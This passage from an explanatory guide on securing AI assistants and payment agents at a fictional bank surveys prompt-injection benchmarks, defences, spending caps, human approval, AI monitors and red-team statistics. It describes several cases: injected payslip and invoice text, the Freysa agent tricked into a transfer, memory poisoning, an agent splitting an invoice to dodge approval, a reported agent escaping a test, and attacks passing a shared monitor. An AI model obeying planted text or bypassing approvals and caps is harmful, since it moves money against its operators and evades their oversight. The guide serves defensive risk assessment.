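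FinVault tests direct attacks, which arrive as user requests, so its results reveal little about attacks through payslips. Yang and colleagues report that insurance tasks were the easiest to attack, perhaps because claims involve more judgement than loans. But their list of scenarios puts an insurance-claims review under credit and a review of international transfers under securities, so this comparison is doubtful.

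AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests indirect prompt injection by having an agent do a user's task while reading text that contains planted instructions. Only 16 of the benchmark's 97 tasks involve banking, according to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026).

*aiAuthZ* (July 2026) reported results for two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. None of the 20 attacks on each model worked, even without added defences. However, if 10% of attacks worked on a model, it would still have a 12% chance of resisting 20 independent ones. The attacks also all used the same standard wording, which has been public for two years, so developers may have trained their models to resist it.

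*FraudBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for banking agents, has a similar limit. It covers disputes, cards and payments under a bank's own policies, but its current version uses a fixed set of scenarios and leaves attacks that adapt to the model to future work.

### Why one model has several success rates

Published attack success rates for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

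Opus 4.5 did much worse in two other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on one that used strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the contest. In the other, Anthropic used its own automated attacker on an agent in a web browser.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public contest, all attempts | 0.5% |
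| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's attacker in a browser, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's attacker in a browser, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The contest figure is low partly because it includes beginners' attempts and early drafts. But the contestants could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a loan applicant would lack. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results don't show how often attacks happen in practice.

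Models newer than Opus 4.5 resist injection better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

These figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's used 1,130, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that single attacks on Opus 4.8 worked 7% of the time in a coding environment and about 31% in a browser, both without Anthropic's safeguards. Larkfield's assistant reads payslips, which none of these tests cover, so the bank has to run its own tests.

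### Training the model to resist

Only the developer can do most of this training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to write injections and trains the model to stay on task when it reads them. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. These tests used the same family of automated attacker as the training, so the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide.

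OpenAI says the training preserves the model's ability to do legitimate work, but it gives no figure for lost usefulness with these results. Larkfield can measure any loss by running the old and new models on the same 100 ordinary loan files and comparing the summaries.

### Is a filter or a firm instruction enough?

Firmly telling the model to ignore any orders in documents can help, but the bank's instruction is more text in the same prompt, and the model may still follow orders in the payslip. In FinVault, attacks that told the agent to override its instructions succeeded 3.7% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.5% of the time with Qwen3-Max, so an instruction that protects one model may do little to protect another.

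*Spotlighting*, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, has had mixed results. David C cites Microsoft research in which it made injection harder. In the banking tests in *aiAuthZ*, however, successful attacks on one model rose from none to two in 20 with spotlighting, a difference that could be chance.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, first against AgentDojo's standard attack and then against attacks that adapted to the defence. The table shows results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and ProtectAI are filters, which are usually smaller models that check each document and remove or block text that looks like an instruction. DRIFT restricts the agent to steps that fit the user's request.

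| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapting attack | Loss of ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

Without any defence, the adapting attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all three defences helped. But a bank that tested PIGuard only against the fixed attack would have concluded it was perfect. Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt, because a filter learns to recognise the wording of known attacks and an attacker can choose other words. David C makes the same point about lists of banned phrases.

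These rates may be lower on newer models. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapting attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Much of the research still uses older models. *FinHarness* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o-mini to test a defence for financial agents. The gap between fixed and adapting attacks therefore matters more to Larkfield than the exact rates.

Filters also block honest customers. Yang and colleagues tested three safety models as filters on FinVault. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61%) but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged 44% of legitimate requests and only 37% of attacks. If LLaMA Guard 4's rates held for loan files and five in every 1,000 files contained an injection, it would catch about three of the five and flag about 298 honest applicants.

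A filter is still useful as one of several defences. For example, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. But the bank has to plan for the attacks that get through.

Giving the model a narrower task can also reduce the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the user left more of the decision to the document. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time when the user let the document determine what to do, and 17% when the request fully specified the task. "State the net pay on this payslip" is therefore a safer request than "do whatever this application needs".

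### Separating the reader from the rest

The bank can also separate the component that reads outside text from the component that acts. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has one language model plan the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the documents. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block private data from being sent to an address found in a stranger's email.

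Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. CaMeL's designers had reported a smaller drop in 2025, from 84% of AgentDojo's tasks completed without CaMeL to 77% with it.

At Larkfield, a reading component could enter the net pay in a form as a number and the pay date as a date. A writing component that never receives the payslip would use the form to write a summary and decide which papers to request. The applicant's sentence doesn't fit in a number field, so it can't reach the writing component and make it send an email. But the reading component might still enter 3,900 as his net pay. The form also has no room for a letter explaining a career break, which an honest applicant may need the officer to see.

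### Restricting what an output can trigger

Larkfield can limit the harm from injections it doesn't recognise. It could restrict the assistant to choosing from a list of standard emails, and have software send them only to the address on the application. Applicants with unusual questions would then have to wait for a member of staff.

A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, according to a rule David C relays from a discussion among developers. Under this rule, an assistant reading an applicant's payslip could open the applicant's file but nobody else's.

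Restrictions can also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a list of approved payees cut the share of ordinary banking tasks that the agents completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. Both models had already resisted every attack without the list, so it had no measured security benefit in this test. The list would still apply if an attacker found wording that fooled the model, but the 20 attacks could not test that.

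Other restrictions interfere less with ordinary tasks. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, held the success rate of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. It lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points on any model tested.

### Checking the summary against the record

None of these restrictions stops a false income from appearing in a summary, because the assistant still has to write the summary. As with the credit models, the bank has to check the figure against an independent source. If the applicant already has his salary paid into a Larkfield account, ordinary software can compare the summary with the deposits. If the summary lists a monthly income of £3,900 but the monthly deposits are £1,900, a person should review it.

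This check also catches a forged payslip, which contains no injection for a filter to find. It takes time, especially for people with two jobs or irregular pay. If the officer handles 60 applications a day and a tenth of the honest ones don't match, she has about six extra files to examine each day.

AutoDojo and FinVault don't measure the benefit of such a check, so Larkfield has to measure it itself. The assessor can change the income in 100 summaries and count how many the software flags. If it flags 95, she should look at what the other five have in common, since an attacker might be able to produce more like them.

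### Wrong answers without an attacker

Language models also invent information when nobody is attacking them. If an applicant forgets to upload a payslip, the assistant may still state an income, because most summaries contain one and the model predicts likely text. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the US bank Ally warned customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions or generate inaccurate information.

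Injection filters don't help here because the file contains no hidden instruction, but better models do. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often they failed to mention that they couldn't search. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, but it still made some.

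A wrong answer can be expensive without being a security problem. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot, which nobody had attacked, gave him wrong information about a discounted fare.

A language model's invented answer becomes a security problem when someone can cause it on purpose or profit from it. If applicants learn that an assistant guesses a generous income from a blurred payslip, they will upload blurred payslips. If a bank's chatbot keeps inventing the same telephone number for the fraud department, a criminal could try to obtain that number and answer the calls. An invented answer can also disable a control, for example if the assistant reports that it has checked an applicant against a fraud list when it hasn't.

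### Testing Larkfield's assistant

Larkfield's assessor estimates how often the assistant goes wrong without an attacker by running 100 old applications with known incomes through it unchanged, then again with the payslips removed. Suppose one summary in the first run gives the wrong income, and four in the second run still state an income. The assistant must have guessed those four incomes or taken them from another document.

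Next, a tester adds text addressed to the model. He tries visible letters, white text and text inside images, and he may reword each attempt up to ten times after seeing the summary. If 13 of the 100 summaries now give a false income, the injections probably caused about 12 of them. A real applicant doesn't see the summary, so the assessor also records how many injections succeed on the first attempt. She checks the emails separately, because an injection might leave the summary correct and change only what the assistant sends.

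The tester repeats the test with each defence switched on and counts the honest applications that the defence delays or spoils. Her report gives the model version, the number of attempts and the defences in use, because a rate is hard to interpret without them.

Finally, she tests the loan officer by slipping 20 altered summaries into a week's work, with the real payslips attached. She stops any resulting loan before the bank pays it out. If the officer notices only three of the altered summaries, the officer's approval is not much of a safeguard, and the assistant belongs in Tier 2.

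## Limiting agents that can move money

Larkfield's assessor has to find out how often outside text misleads the payments agent, as she did for the loan assistant. She also has to find out what a misled agent could do and what would stop it.

### From text to a payment

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns the text into actions.

Suppose Larkfield's agent receives an invoice from Harrow Paper, an invented supplier. The software sends the model the invoice, the bank's instructions and a list of tools, such as "search orders", "add payee" and "make payment". The model writes a short plan, then the name of a tool and the details that tool needs. The software runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again to get the next step. After a few rounds, the model writes "make payment" with an account number and an amount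 of £1,840. The software logs in to the payment system with credentials the bank has lent the agent and sends the money.

The payment system checks that the credentials are valid, that the agent is allowed to make payments and that the account exists. If the model enters a criminal's account number because it followed an instruction in the invoice, the payment passes all these checks.

In a rule-based payment program, programmers fix the order of the steps, so a check they put before the payment step will apply to every payment. An agent's steps can differ from one invoice to the next, and it may skip a step or combine tools in ways nobody planned. Larkfield had a good reason to give the agent each of its tools, but "add payee" and "make payment" together let it pay anyone. The assessor therefore has to review combinations of tools as well as each tool alone.

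Agents are more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. In a June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), regulators warned that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18%. JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said that longer-running ones were not yet secure enough for corporate use, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

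### Borrowing the agent's access

A criminal who wanted to send payments from Larkfield's systems would normally have to steal a password and get past a second login check. He can skip both by influencing the agent, which has already logged in. Prompt injection is one way, but an ordinary lie may be enough. He could send an email saying that Harrow Paper has changed banks and giving a new account number. Criminals have fooled accounts clerks with this kind of email for years. An injection filter would not catch it, because it contains no instruction to the model.

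Some agents save notes for later tasks. If Larkfield's agent saves the false account number from the email, it will use that number for next month's invoice even if staff have deleted the email. The Financial Stability Board lists this risk as memory poisoning.

In November 2024, the developers of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, invited the public to talk it into giving the money away, which they had instructed it never to do. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of the fees went into the prize. After 481 messages had failed, a player told the agent that its tool for approving transfers was for incoming money, then offered to donate $100. The agent used the tool and sent him about $47,000. The case shows that a written prohibition is a poor substitute for a limit in the software that sends the money. It is not evidence of how often thieves succeed, because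 Freysa was a game whose players knew the risks.

In March 2025 someone took about $106,000 in cryptocurrency from AIXBT, an agent that posts market commentary. Its developers said the intruder got into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions. This was a conventional break-in, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible, while a bank may be able to stop or recover a payment.

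### Does harm require a hacker?

Scripps News reports that an agent can cause harm even if no one has hacked or tampered with it. It quotes Jake Williams of the cybersecurity research firm IANS, who describes a rogue agent as one that carries out its task in a way its developer or user did not anticipate.

Suppose Larkfield tells its agent to pay every invoice by its due date and to get approval for payments above £5,000. An £8,000 invoice is due today and the approver has gone home. The agent sends two payments of £4,000, which meets the deadline and keeps each payment within the limit, but nobody has approved the £8,000. A rule-based program would split the invoice only if a programmer had written code to do that.

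If the payment system takes too long to reply, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again. Conventional software has the same problem. In both cases, the fix is for the payment system to refuse a second payment for the same invoice number.

Stronger evidence comes from outside banking. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was one of several incidents that made policymakers more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards.

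Larkfield's assessor should therefore include ordinary conflicts in her tests, since these can arise without hostile content in an invoice. She can give a copy of the agent 50 invoices with a close deadline and an absent approver, a missing purchase order or a failing tool, and count how often it bypasses a control.

### Customers who bring their own agents

Banks also have to deal with agents they did not build or choose. Some customers give a personal AI assistant their bank username and password so it can log in for them. In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found such agents operating in customers' accounts.

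Most of the agents were following their users' instructions but lacked the bank's permission, an Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In other cases, an agent appeared to act without the customer's authorisation, for example by phoning the bank with a complaint.

The evidence for this second kind of behaviour is thin. Two people told Reuters that banks were blocking outside agents, but the claim that agents had gone beyond their instructions came only from Axios, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Morgan Stanley, which Axios named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds that no confirmed reports show customers losing money through the activity that Reuters and Axios described. The number of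 attempts may also be small. Charles Schwab, a broker with tens of millions of accounts, told investors that it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, though that figure excludes any agents it failed to detect.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected that agents acting with a customer's permission are "in no way cyberattacks", even if they break the bank's terms. A banking source similarly told Reuters that a bank can't automatically call the activity unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily. They are right about the login, but a customer who lets an agent into her account has not approved everything it then does. If she asks why her balance is low and the agent moves £500 out of her savings to top up the account, she has not authorised that transfer.

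The bank can't easily tell whether an agent is doing what the customer asked. It sees a correct username and password, and may work out from the speed and pattern of the clicks that software is using them. It doesn't see the customer's instructions, because she gave them to another company's assistant. An agent using a password supplied by a thief would look much the same. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish one agent from another, and a customer's agent from one that has gone rogue, Mother Jones reports.

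### What the banks have restricted

JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Citigroup still lets customers grant read-only access through approved providers. Schwab is developing connections that would let an agent see balances and do research. It plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to set that restriction itself.

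Read-only access removes the most direct risk, and Sacks also suggested it to banks that want to limit agents. But it still lets the agent see private information. An attacker who learned from a customer's agent that she was about to pay a builder £12,000 would know when to send her a false invoice.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason to ask the banks for evidence when they describe the danger, but an agent that can move savings to a better account can also move them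 to a thief's.

Nobody has settled who pays when an outside agent sends money by mistake. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave their login to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. These rules were not written with software agents in mind. According to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*, Bank of America says it will keep its restrictions while it works out who is liable, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are changing their customer terms to address the question.

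### Giving each agent its own identity

If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't cut it off without locking her out too, and the bank's records show her name beside everything the agent does. Separate credentials solve both problems. The bank could issue a digital key that names the agent and the customer, lets the agent read one account, and expires after 90 days. The customer could cancel the key without changing her password.

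A bank's own agents need separate identities for the same reason. Larkfield's agent shares a login with three members of the accounts team, so when the assessor finds an unfamiliar payee, she can't tell who added it. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some financial firms' "digital employees" had company logins, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. BNY, a US bank, used one agent to check payment instructions and another to find weaknesses in its software and write repairs, which a manager had to approve. Neither agent had broad access to company information.

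The Financial Stability Board advises firms to give agents, and any agents those agents start, only the permissions they need for the task. Staff should also look for unexpected use of those permissions. If Larkfield's agent normally opens one supplier record per invoice but opens 300 for today's invoice, someone should find out why. But an agent that pays a criminal after reading a false email is using its own identity and normal permissions, so neither precaution would stop that payment.

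### Working out a spending limit

Many firms already make staff get approval for payments above a certain amount. Suppose a shop owner's agent needs her approval for any payment above £1,000. An attacker who controls the agent can have it make 40 payments of £950, a total of £38,000, without her reviewing any of them.

A limit on the daily total works much better here. With a cap of £2,000 a day, the agent makes two payments totalling £1,900, and the payment software refuses a third because it would bring the total to £2,850. The cap has to be in that software. If it is only in the agent's instructions, the model may add up the payments wrongly or follow an attacker's text instead.

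If a £2,000 daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can send £1,900 just before and £1,900 just after. Checking each payment against the total for the past 24 hours prevents this. If the owner has five agents with a £2,000 cap each, an attacker who fools them all can take £9,500, so she should put the cap on her account instead. A patient attacker can still take £1,900 a day for 20 days, or £38,000 in total, so she also needs a monthly cap or has to read her statements.

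Larkfield can't use a £2,000 cap, because its agent pays 400 invoices a day. If these average £600, the normal total is £240,000. Even a cap of £300,000 would leave a thief £60,000 on an ordinary day. The bank can set a much tighter limit on payments to accounts the agent has never paid before. If the agent normally makes ten of these a day, worth £6,000 in total, a £10,000 cap would rarely delay an honest supplier. An attacker who invented 40 suppliers could get at most £10,000.

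### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which tools and data the agent can use | Misuse of permitted tools |
| Payee list | Where money can go | False invoices from listed payees |
| Cumulative cap | Total loss in a period | Losses below the cap, repeated each period |
| Delay | Speed of loss | Payments that nobody checks during the delay |
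| Separate identity | Uncertainty about who acted | Wrong actions under the right identity |
| Approval trigger | Unusual or large payments | Payments just outside the trigger; careless approval |
| Shutdown | Further loss after someone notices | Everything the agent did before then |

A payee list protects the bank only if the agent can't edit it. Even then, it can block legitimate work, as it did for a fifth of the agents' ordinary tasks in the *aiAuthZ* tests described earlier. Larkfield could let its agent propose a new payee and have a staff member phone the supplier to confirm, using a number already on file or from an independent directory. A number from the invoice wouldn't be safe, since a criminal may answer it.

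A four-hour delay on payments to new accounts gives a supplier or customer time to notice a mistake, but only if the bank tells them about the payment. The delay may also make urgent payments late. Delays and phone calls therefore suit payments to new or changed accounts better than payments on hundreds of routine invoices.

How much money a shutdown saves depends on how quickly someone acts. If a misled agent sends £950 every ten seconds, it moves £5,700 a minute. If staff take 15 minutes to notice and stop it, the loss is £85,500. With the shop owner's cap, the loss would still be £1,900. The Financial Stability Board describes shutdown as a range, from stopping an agent completely to handing its work over to people in stages. In either case, staff should cancel the agent's credentials in the payment system, because typing "stop" to the model leaves them active. They should also check for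 payments already in the queue.

### Does human approval make an agent safe?

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, has argued that a person should stay involved when money leaves an account. That works for a customer who pays a few bills a week. But if Larkfield's agent grew to 2,000 payments a day and a person had to approve each one, at 20 seconds each the approvals would take about 11 hours a day.

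In twenty seconds, a reviewer can only glance at a name and an amount. If opening the invoice, finding the order and comparing the account numbers takes two minutes for each payment, the reviews take 67 hours, or a full working day for nine people. Larkfield would then save little by using an agent.

People also check less carefully when nearly everything they see is correct. If four of the 2,000 payments are wrong, a reviewer sees 499 good ones for each bad one. The Financial Stability Board says it is a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight, and advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of these payments. Larkfield can test the reviewers by planting false requests that can't lead to a real payment, much like the altered summaries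 in the loan officer's test.

Requiring a second approval may help less than it seems. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bad payments independently, 16% will get past both. But if the second reviewer assumes that the first has checked properly, close to 40% will get through.

Reviewers also need reliable information. If the agent writes the description they see, an attacker who misleads the agent can mislead them too. Larkfield's software should show reviewers the amount and account number taken from the payment order, and whether the bank has paid that account before. The approval should be valid only for that account and amount, so that the agent can't change either afterwards. European payment rules similarly require that, for many online payments, a customer's approval code work only for the stated amount and payee.

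Even a careful person can approve a bad payment if the evidence for it is false, as it was on the deepfake video call at Arup.

Larkfield will probably get more from its reviewers by sending them fewer requests. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 payments involve a new account, a changed account number, a missing order or an unusual amount. Reviewing only those, at two minutes each, takes three hours and 20 minutes. The cap on total spending has to cover the other 1,900, because an attacker who learns what triggers a review will try to avoid it.

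### From "synthetic employees" to approval triggers

In its June 2026 draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms with growing numbers of agents adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It removed this suggestion from the final guidance, published on 15 October. The Board now advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports.

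The usual controls on a new employee also work for an agent. A new clerk gets her own login, a manager, limited access and a spending limit, and loses her login when she leaves. But a manager who has watched a clerk process 1,000 invoices correctly can reasonably expect her to be suspicious of an invoice that tells her to ignore the bank's rules. The same record gives much less assurance about an agent. An agent's mistake is also less likely than a clerk's to be isolated, because every copy of the agent may make it at the same time.

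An agent can also change faster than a clerk. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final guidance notes that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. If Larkfield gives its agent a tool for editing suppliers' email addresses, an attacker might use it to redirect the message that would have warned the real supplier. The bank should repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool, even if the language model hasn't changed.

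The Financial Stability Board also strengthened its advice on approval. Its final guidance says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The June draft had already suggested human approval or two approvers for transactions above a certain value, so the idea isn't new, but it now gets more emphasis. This is sensible because a rule like "a person must approve every payment to a changed account number" is much easier to test than "a human will oversee the agent". The guidance isn't binding on banks, and it doesn't solve the problem of the reviewer with 11 hours of work.

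### Software that watches the agent

The June draft acknowledged that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. The Financial Stability Board said that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI, with people still accountable for the result.

A monitoring model can leave few enough payments for a person to check. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day, four of them bad, and the monitor examines them all. If it catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it flags about 24 a day, which a person can check in 48 minutes at two minutes each. The monitor can also hold each payment before it is sent.

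Nobody reviews the payments that the monitor approves. If the monitor uses the same language model as the agent and checks the same invoice, a sentence that causes the agent to make a bad payment may also get past the monitor. An attacker who finds one invoice that passes both can then send many like it. Scripps News reports that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, says banks have spent months building AI defences against rogue agents, but this doesn't show how well those defences work.

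Larkfield can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor only the account number, amount, time and payment history, without the invoice. The monitor will then miss fraud that is visible only in the invoice, such as a charge for goods that nobody ordered. Random checks of the payments it passed would find its mistakes slowly. If the monitor misses one bad payment every two or three days and staff check 40 passed payments a day, they will find a missed one about once every four months. The bank can learn sooner how often the monitor misses bad payments by planting false ones.

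### New limits for Larkfield's agent

Larkfield's assessor first stops the agent from adding payees. Staff now phone each supplier whose account is new or changed, which takes one hour and 40 minutes a day for ten suppliers at ten minutes each. She also gives the agent its own login. The payment software now rejects duplicate invoice numbers and adds up all payments for an invoice before applying the £5,000 limit, so the agent can no longer avoid approval by splitting an £8,000 invoice into smaller payments.

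She also caps the daily total at £300,000, which reduces the worst loss in her threat table from £2 million a day. At the end of the month, when the agent might handle 600 invoices worth £360,000, the cap will stop legitimate payments. Two managers can raise it for the day, but the agent can't.

She then sends a copy of the agent 40 false invoices for £950 each from new suppliers. The old settings would have let the copy pay all 40, but the payment software now holds them all for a phone call. Next she tries an invoice from Harrow Paper, which Larkfield has paid for years, that charges £4,900 for £490 worth of paper. The account is on the list, the amount is under £5,000 and the daily total is normal, so the payment goes through. She adds a written rule that holds any invoice more than 5% above its order.

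## Turning test results into a risk decision

Larkfield's payments manager wants to end the phone calls that staff make before the agent pays a new or changed account. The calls take one hour and 40 minutes a day, and he thinks the agent could check the accounts itself. He adds that a security company tested the bank's systems last month and found no way in. To answer him, the assessor needs to know what that test covered, how often an attacker could fool the agent, and roughly how much the bank would lose in a year.

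### What each test examines

In a conventional *penetration test*, testers try to break into a firm's computers as an intruder would, for example through outdated software or a weak password. The NCSC's *Adversary simulation* covers a broader exercise, also called red teaming, which tests how well an organisation prevents, detects and responds to cyber attacks. AI red-teaming takes its name from that exercise, but its testers target how a model responds to inputs and may never try to break into a computer system.

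*Model validation* means checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its outputs with what happened later. Larkfield's validators compare the card-fraud model's scores with the payments that customers dispute. The thieves in those records faced an earlier version of the model, so the comparison doesn't show what thieves will do once they learn what the new version misses.

| Test | What the testers do at Larkfield | What they would normally miss |
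|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Try to break into the payment system | An email that misleads the agent |
| Model validation | Compare fraud scores with later disputes | A thief who adapts his payments to the model |
| AI red-teaming | Send the agent false emails and invoices | A weak password on the agent's server |

A bank could run penetration tests, model validation and red-teaming and still miss the bribed clerk in Larkfield's threat table. Penetration testers would see an employee using his own login to do his job. Validators would compare the model's scores with labels he had written. Red-teamers attacking the finished model wouldn't know which shop he had chosen as the trigger.

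Validators and red-teamers may also overlook the loan officer, so the assessor tested her separately with altered summaries. The assessor can find such gaps by writing down which test covered each row of the threat table and looking for rows with no test.

### Does a clean penetration test show that an AI system is secure?

At Larkfield, the security company spent two weeks trying to break into the payment system but sent the agent no emails. Its result is good evidence that the bank's passwords and servers are secure, but a criminal who emails the agent doesn't need to break in. The National Law Review makes the same point about poisoning and model extraction.

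Larkfield's security software may not detect such an attack either, because an agent that pays a criminal produces the same log entries as one that pays a supplier. According to a commentary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks’ Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC recognises that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions.

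Penetration tests are still necessary, because attacking a model won't reveal a way into its control dashboard, which the AIXBT thief used. Some security companies now include prompt injection in their penetration tests, and a clean result from one of those would mean more. The manager should therefore check the contract to see which inputs the testers tried and how many times.

### Running a red-team exercise

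Red-teamers need a goal that they can clearly reach or fail to reach. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests stating a system's limits in terms that a bank can test. A limit such as "never pays an account that belongs to someone other than the supplier" gives testers a specific rule to try to break, unlike a description such as "helps staff with invoices."

The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat anything a system does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. By that standard, it was a control failure when the agent split an £8,000 invoice to avoid the approval limit, even if the invoice was genuine.

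Larkfield's assessor tests the version the manager wants, in which the agent compares an email about a new account with the supplier's record and decides for itself whether to accept the new account. She connects a copy of the agent, with the same language model, instructions and tools, to an imitation payment system. The testers may email the agent, as a criminal could, but they can't read its instructions. They succeed only if the payment system records an account they control as the supplier's. It isn't enough for the agent to write that it will change the account.

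She also sends the copy some genuine requests to change account details. An agent that rejected every email would resist all the attacks, but staff would have to handle every honest supplier's request by hand.

The testers then need time to try different lies, read the agent's replies and rewrite the emails. Once they settle on the most promising wording, they measure how well it works on supplier records they haven't used before.

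Testers need fresh records because luck can make a poor attack look good. If they try 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 5%, there is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed two or more times, for an apparent success rate of 20% or higher. Reporting that figure would exaggerate the danger.

When engineers change the system in response to test results, the testers should look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones, because the change may only make the agent reject one particular sentence.

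### What zero successes can show

Before the testers start practising, they send the copy 300 emails written in advance, and none of them works. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^300. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If about 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of attempts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

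A rate of 1% may sound safe, but criminals can also try 300 times:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Even if an agent resists all 300 attempts in a test, a persistent criminal with a supply of email addresses might still be almost certain to fool it within a few weeks.

### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that each attempt gives new information, but testers often write a few emails and then vary the names and amounts. Suppose the 300 emails came from ten templates, with 30 versions of each. If every version of a template succeeds or fails together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

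Most cases are somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use this formula when the answers within a group resemble each other:

effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 4%. A test with no successes can't show how strong the correlation is, because every result is the same. The assessor therefore has to vary the testers, suppliers and kinds of lie.

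An average success rate of 1% can also describe two different weaknesses. Every email might have a 1% chance of working, or the agent might always accept a new account for one supplier in every 100, because something is wrong with that supplier's record, and never for the others. In the second case, a criminal who sends 300 emails about a single supplier has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 300 suppliers has a 95% chance. Once he finds a supplier that works, he can use it again.

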